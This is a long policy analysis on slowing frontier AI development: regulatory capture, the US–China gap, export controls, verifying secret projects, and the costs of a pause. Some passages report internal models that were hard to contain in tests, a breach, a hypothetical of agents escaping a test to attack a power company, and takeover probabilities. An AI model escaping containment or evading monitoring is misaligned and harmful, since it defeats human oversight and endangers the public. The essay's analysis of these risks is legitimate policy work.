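| Proposal | Who probably gains | Has its sponsor paid first? | Does it reach small companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
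| Embedded evaluators | Companies that already host them | Yes, Anthropic has started | No |
| Wait before using a new model in research | Followers, who can catch up | Partly, Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 60 to 90 | No |
| Common limit on speed | Current leaders | No, Anthropic will slow down only with the others | Only if they reach the frontier |
| Antitrust exemption | Companies in the talks | It costs the sponsors nothing | It doesn't bind them, but may leave them out |
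| Anthropic's draft bill | Companies with large legal teams | Partly, Anthropic already tests its models | Increasingly |

Anthropic looks best on the evaluators and worst on the speed limit, and the speed limit matters most for the race. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would reassure a company that fears losing its place, but it also describes a frozen ranking. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea too, and their companies had less reason to want Anthropic's lead made permanent, though all of the companies would benefit from keeping out newcomers.

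California's law supports the companies' defence, since it covers only a handful of developers. Amodei has said that the $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York protect smaller companies. Some start-ups dispute this, and their complaint is plausible. A bank that buys from both OpenAI and a start-up may demand the same safety documents from each, and a start-up that expects to grow has to prepare early. Frazier does not estimate the start-ups' costs.

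The capture charge is stronger against a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress. The draft defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks predicts that the bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The cost of training at that threshold partly supports his prediction. A run of that size would take about two weeks on the 20,000 chips of the earlier example and cost about $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups could raise. But Sacks also says that some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill covered only true frontier companies. Congress could narrow the bill in this way by raising the threshold.

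Safety advocates complained that the same bill was too weak and would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

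Both complaints can be right. A bill that sets a low threshold for requiring paperwork and a high one for blocking models would burden many developers but stop few dangerous models. An incumbent with a large legal team would do well under such a law, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended that.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas as a bill. He said the draft went to a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

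If this is an attempt at regulatory capture, it has not gone well so far. The administration has disparaged the exemption, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals.

### Does the motive matter?

A limit on research compute slows Anthropic's research by the same amount whether Amodei fears a catastrophe or wants to protect his lead. The companies in Gan's model are entirely selfish, yet the common rule that benefits them all also makes a catastrophe much less likely. So even if companies would profit from a limit, that doesn't prove the limit is useless.

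A company's motives matter more where a rule leaves room for judgment. Someone has to choose the evaluators and decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A company that wants to protect its lead will push for choices that favor it, and outsiders may not notice.

Calls to slow down also didn't begin with the companies that now make them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and neither had a frontier company to protect. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. (Musk signed too and announced xAI within months, so a signature proves little about what someone will do next.)

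The people who signed July's pacing statement did so as individuals. They include Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Many staff own shares in their employers, so they have a financial interest, but most have far less to gain from a favourable rule than a founder does. Karpf, who has no stake in any of these companies, agrees with the signatories about the danger and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

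### Rules that are harder to capture

A public agency should write the rules and employ the inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. It also finds a weakness in OpenAI's blueprint, under which a federal body would evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the evaluators missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would do little to restrain companies.

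Good inspectors are affordable. Two hundred of them at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about ten hours in the third quarter. The government could collect the money through a levy on frontier companies and set the salaries itself. It could also make inspectors wait, say, two years before working for a company they had inspected. That would answer much of Karpf's objection, though it might deter some good candidates.

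Company experts would still have to explain how their systems work. At the G7 summit in June, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable.

Open records would make it easier to see who had shaped a rule. The public learned the details of Anthropic's bill only because Politico obtained a confidential draft. Agencies could publish the drafts companies send them, a log of their meetings with companies, and the reasons for each exception, withholding only details that would help an attacker.

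Expiry dates would force legislators to reconsider rules that turn out to protect incumbents. Frazier complains that many state AI laws lack both expiry dates and adequate support for collecting data on whether they work. But companies could end a limit that has an expiry date by lobbying to delay its renewal. Expiry dates make the most sense for antitrust exemptions and compute thresholds, which go out of date quickly, and the least sense for the duty to report accidents.

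Companies already at the frontier should have no vote on who may join them. The regulator should publish its criteria, apply them to everyone and let newcomers catch up to the current ceiling. The drawback is that in most models of AI races, an extra frontier company adds to the danger. If a government decides to limit the number of companies for that reason, it should do so openly and not leave the choice to the incumbents.

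Competition authorities would also have to keep monitoring prices. Suppose a ceiling holds the leading companies back until an imitator can do a job for $20 that a leader does for $80. If the leader keeps both its price and its customers, high switching costs or restrictive contracts may be preventing those customers from leaving, and the authority should investigate.

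## Would a slowdown be overtaken abroad or hidden inside companies?

An American limit on development speed would not bind Chinese companies, so foreign competition restricts how long a slowdown can last. If American companies could break the limit without anyone noticing, secret projects would also reduce how much it slowed development.

### How far behind is China?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) describes the lead growing from between three and six months to nine. The nine-month figure is mostly a prediction about new American restrictions, so it is too early to rely on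 it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the American lead over open-weight models is about the same.

The gap in compute is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and public documents to examine Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and will probably stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think China's rapid construction of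 power plants could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to run, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

These comparisons leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that this rented capacity would equal 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the US restricted remote access in November.

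### How long could the United States pause?

Chinese companies stay close with so little compute partly by distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped, there would soon be nothing new to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks China would need about a year to catch up after a complete American halt, even though it is only four to eight months behind.

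Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by L months, measured at the American pace before the slowdown. If American companies move at a fraction u of that pace during the slowdown and Chinese companies at a fraction v, the gap closes after L/(v − u) months.

| Chinese pace (v) | Six-month lead, US halts | Nine-month lead, US halts | Six-month lead, US at a quarter of its earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
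| 100% | 6 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 36 months | The gap never closes |

The middle row fits the AI Futures Project's estimate. On its figures, a partial slowdown could delay the frontier more than a halt. A halt would delay it by 12 months before China caught up. If American companies instead continued at a quarter of their earlier pace, their lead would last 24 months. The frontier would advance by six months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay would be 18 months. The advantage over a halt would be smaller in practice, because new American models would give Chinese companies more to copy.

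A government would be unwise to use up the whole lead, since estimates of its length differ by several months. If it kept three months in reserve, the 12-month halt would shrink to six months.

Even so, a slowdown of this length could be valuable. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation could lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. Gan's result for a 12-month delay is similar, at 47%. His lowest figures require years of delay, which the US could not manage alone without losing its lead. The US could end a slowdown early if China were about to overtake it.

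### Chips, copying and theft

The United States can lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Parekh lists three American sources that have helped Chinese companies stay close behind: smuggled chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and the output of American models. In November, the government and the leading companies acted against all three.

The rule on rented chips took effect on 16 November. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who uses their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements because chips might be diverted. If the rule works, China will get much less than the 2.8 million chips' worth forecast in October.

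The best chip China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. That would allow a lot of chips, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China has ordered few because it wants to develop its own. The compute gap therefore depends partly on a choice Beijing could change. The institute also warns that checking how buyers inside China use the chips is very difficult.

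Theft could erase most of the American lead. If American companies are nine months ahead but spies can copy each new model within a month of its completion, China is effectively one month behind, however fast the Americans go. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so racing to superhuman AI could let China steal it almost immediately. A slowdown could therefore leave the US with a larger lead when it mattered most, rather than giving the race away, but only if companies used the time to improve security.

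### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

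A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, Washington might take the break-in for an attack. A quick warning from Beijing could help Washington see that it was an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

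Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

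The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported Trump as saying that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The specific commitment Bessent described was that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the outcome sound broader. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

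### Should the US seek an agreement on pace?

The main argument for an international agreement is that it could allow a longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results about companies might also apply to the two countries. If so, each might prefer to slow down as long as it could see the other doing the same. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, criticises the common American view that whoever reaches AGI first wins and everyone else loses. If that view is wrong, both countries have more to gain from restraint than their leaders assume.

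Opponents doubt that China would keep to a deal, or think that winning matters too much to risk. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that America must win the race, and that smuggling and loopholes had probably let a great deal of American AI technology reach China. Smuggling and loopholes are reasons to distrust a deal that nobody can check, but much weaker reasons to refuse one with inspections.

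The two countries would also have to settle who stays ahead. China might refuse to slow down by the same amount as the United States, because that would preserve the American lead. A common ceiling would let China catch up, but Bessent insists that American laboratories must keep their lead.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China and keep the export controls. Anthropic has also asked for tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, which would weaken the cheap Chinese models that compete with its own. Controls could make Beijing less willing to talk, but so far they haven't ended the talks. The Commerce Department issued its new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still agreed on military decisions. An agreement on pace would require much more from both sides.

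### Stronger models inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

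Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and make distillation harder. But the models could still cause a breach like July's, and the company could still use them to build their successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

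A law that covered only releases would encourage companies to keep more models internal. Suppose a company trains a better model every four months and approval for release takes a year. The public would see a model three generations old while the company kept developing new ones at full speed. Such a lag makes it harder for companies to trust each other's restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities shows. Legislators would also have to judge the danger by outdated products.

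### How inspectors could catch a secret project

The most useful check is to count a company's chips and compare them with the work it says they do. Suppose a company has a million chips and declares that 700,000 of them serve customers. It bills customers for 40 trillion tokens a day, and tests show that one chip can produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or 86 million a day. Serving customers would then take about 460,000 chips, leaving 240,000 of the declared chips unaccounted for. Some would be idle at quiet hours, but an inspector would want to see their records.

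Even a small secret project could speed up a company's progress. In Gan's model, a company with a million chips that was limited to using 5% of them for research would progress about 40% faster if it secretly used another 5% (50,000 chips).

Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any month, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it that month. With only ten people, the chance falls to about 10%. AI agents could therefore make whistleblowing less effective, because a company that automates its research can let fewer people know about a secret project.

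| Check | What it can miss | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | What the chips are doing | Yes, outside researchers use them |
| Company reports to regulators | Anything a company leaves out | Yes, in the EU and California, but regulators can't independently confirm compute figures |
| Embedded evaluators | Work outside the systems they can see | Yes, at Anthropic, by invitation |
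| Whistleblowers | Projects with very few staff | Partly. California protects employees who manage serious AI risks, but no American law requires regular interviews |
| Audits of how companies use their chips | Undeclared chips | Only as a proposal |
| Devices that monitor data-centre networks | Training that looks like customer use | Not ready for this purpose |

Companies have also begun sharing internal information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report, according to the AI Futures Project, but the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

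Network monitoring can detect a large training run because its chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers mostly work in smaller groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Monitoring could also expose customers' private data or a company's secrets. AI auditors could reduce that risk, because inspectors can erase their memory after they report whether the company broke the rules.

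The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by the government should be enough to monitor companies inside the United States. Checking on another government is harder, because a state can tamper with monitoring equipment or its supply chain, or build undeclared data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* points to nuclear arms control, where verification let rivals cooperate without trusting each other. That precedent is encouraging, though it is harder to find out what a million chips are computing than to count missiles.

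Satellites help with part of this problem. Cottier and Bye estimated the size of Horinger from outside, so a country would struggle to hide a site that large. Many small sites, or chips inside an ordinary data centre, would be much easier to hide. For now, no one could reliably verify a US–China agreement on pace, though either country could start by limiting its own companies.

### What happens when a pause ends

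Companies would probably go on buying chips during a pause, and researchers would go on having ideas. When the pause ended, progress could jump.

Suppose compute keeps doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, and research speed doubles whenever compute quadruples. After a 12-month pause, research would restart at twice its earlier speed. A milestone that was 12 months away when the pause began would then arrive only seven months late, and one that was 24 months away would arrive about four months late. To delay the nearer milestone by a full year, the pause would have to last about 19 months, which may be longer than the American lead.

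The jump would be smaller if companies ordered fewer chips during the pause, and larger if they stored up ideas and training data. The AI Futures Project expects the problem to be worse for international agreements, because they could last longer and leave more compute unused. In its plan for such an agreement, the US and China would each be able to destroy the other's compute if the deal collapsed. Governments could also end a pause gradually by limiting the number of chips each company may use for research and raising the limit in steps.

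Safety knowledge also accumulates during a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He argues that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Whether this outweighs the jump depends on how fast companies restart. Suppose, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, that safety research raises the level of capability society can handle half as fast as companies advance at full speed. A 12-month pause that starts at that level then creates room for six months of full-speed progress. If companies return to their old speed, the room lasts 12 months, because safety research keeps adding to it. If they restart at twice that speed, it lasts four months. Safety researchers might also work faster after the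 pause, with better tools and more chips, but a pause with no plan for its end could lose much of the room it created.

A pause also leaves existing dangers in place until safety catches up. If the internal models are as hard to control as Axios reported, companies might have to stop using some of them too.

### The cost of waiting

Slower development would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. People who died waiting for a delayed cure would never benefit from it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

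About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, a slowdown that delayed this by a year would result in about six million more deaths. If the slowdown also lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives on average. In the AI Futures Project's example, the reduction is much larger, about 35 percentage points, but it is in the chance of an AI takeover, which might not kill everyone.

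The result reverses for smaller disasters. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, lowering its probability by 35 percentage points would save 350,000 lives on average, far fewer than would be lost because of the delay. People who think extinction is practically impossible therefore have a strong reason to oppose a long slowdown, even if they expect serious accidents.

The six million is probably too high for a one-year slowdown at the frontier. New drugs would still need years of clinical trials, however quickly AI discovered them, and medical researchers could keep using existing models. Some of the chips freed by the slowdown could also go to medical research. But a rule that restricted every large use of AI, including specialised medical models, would lose most of these advantages.
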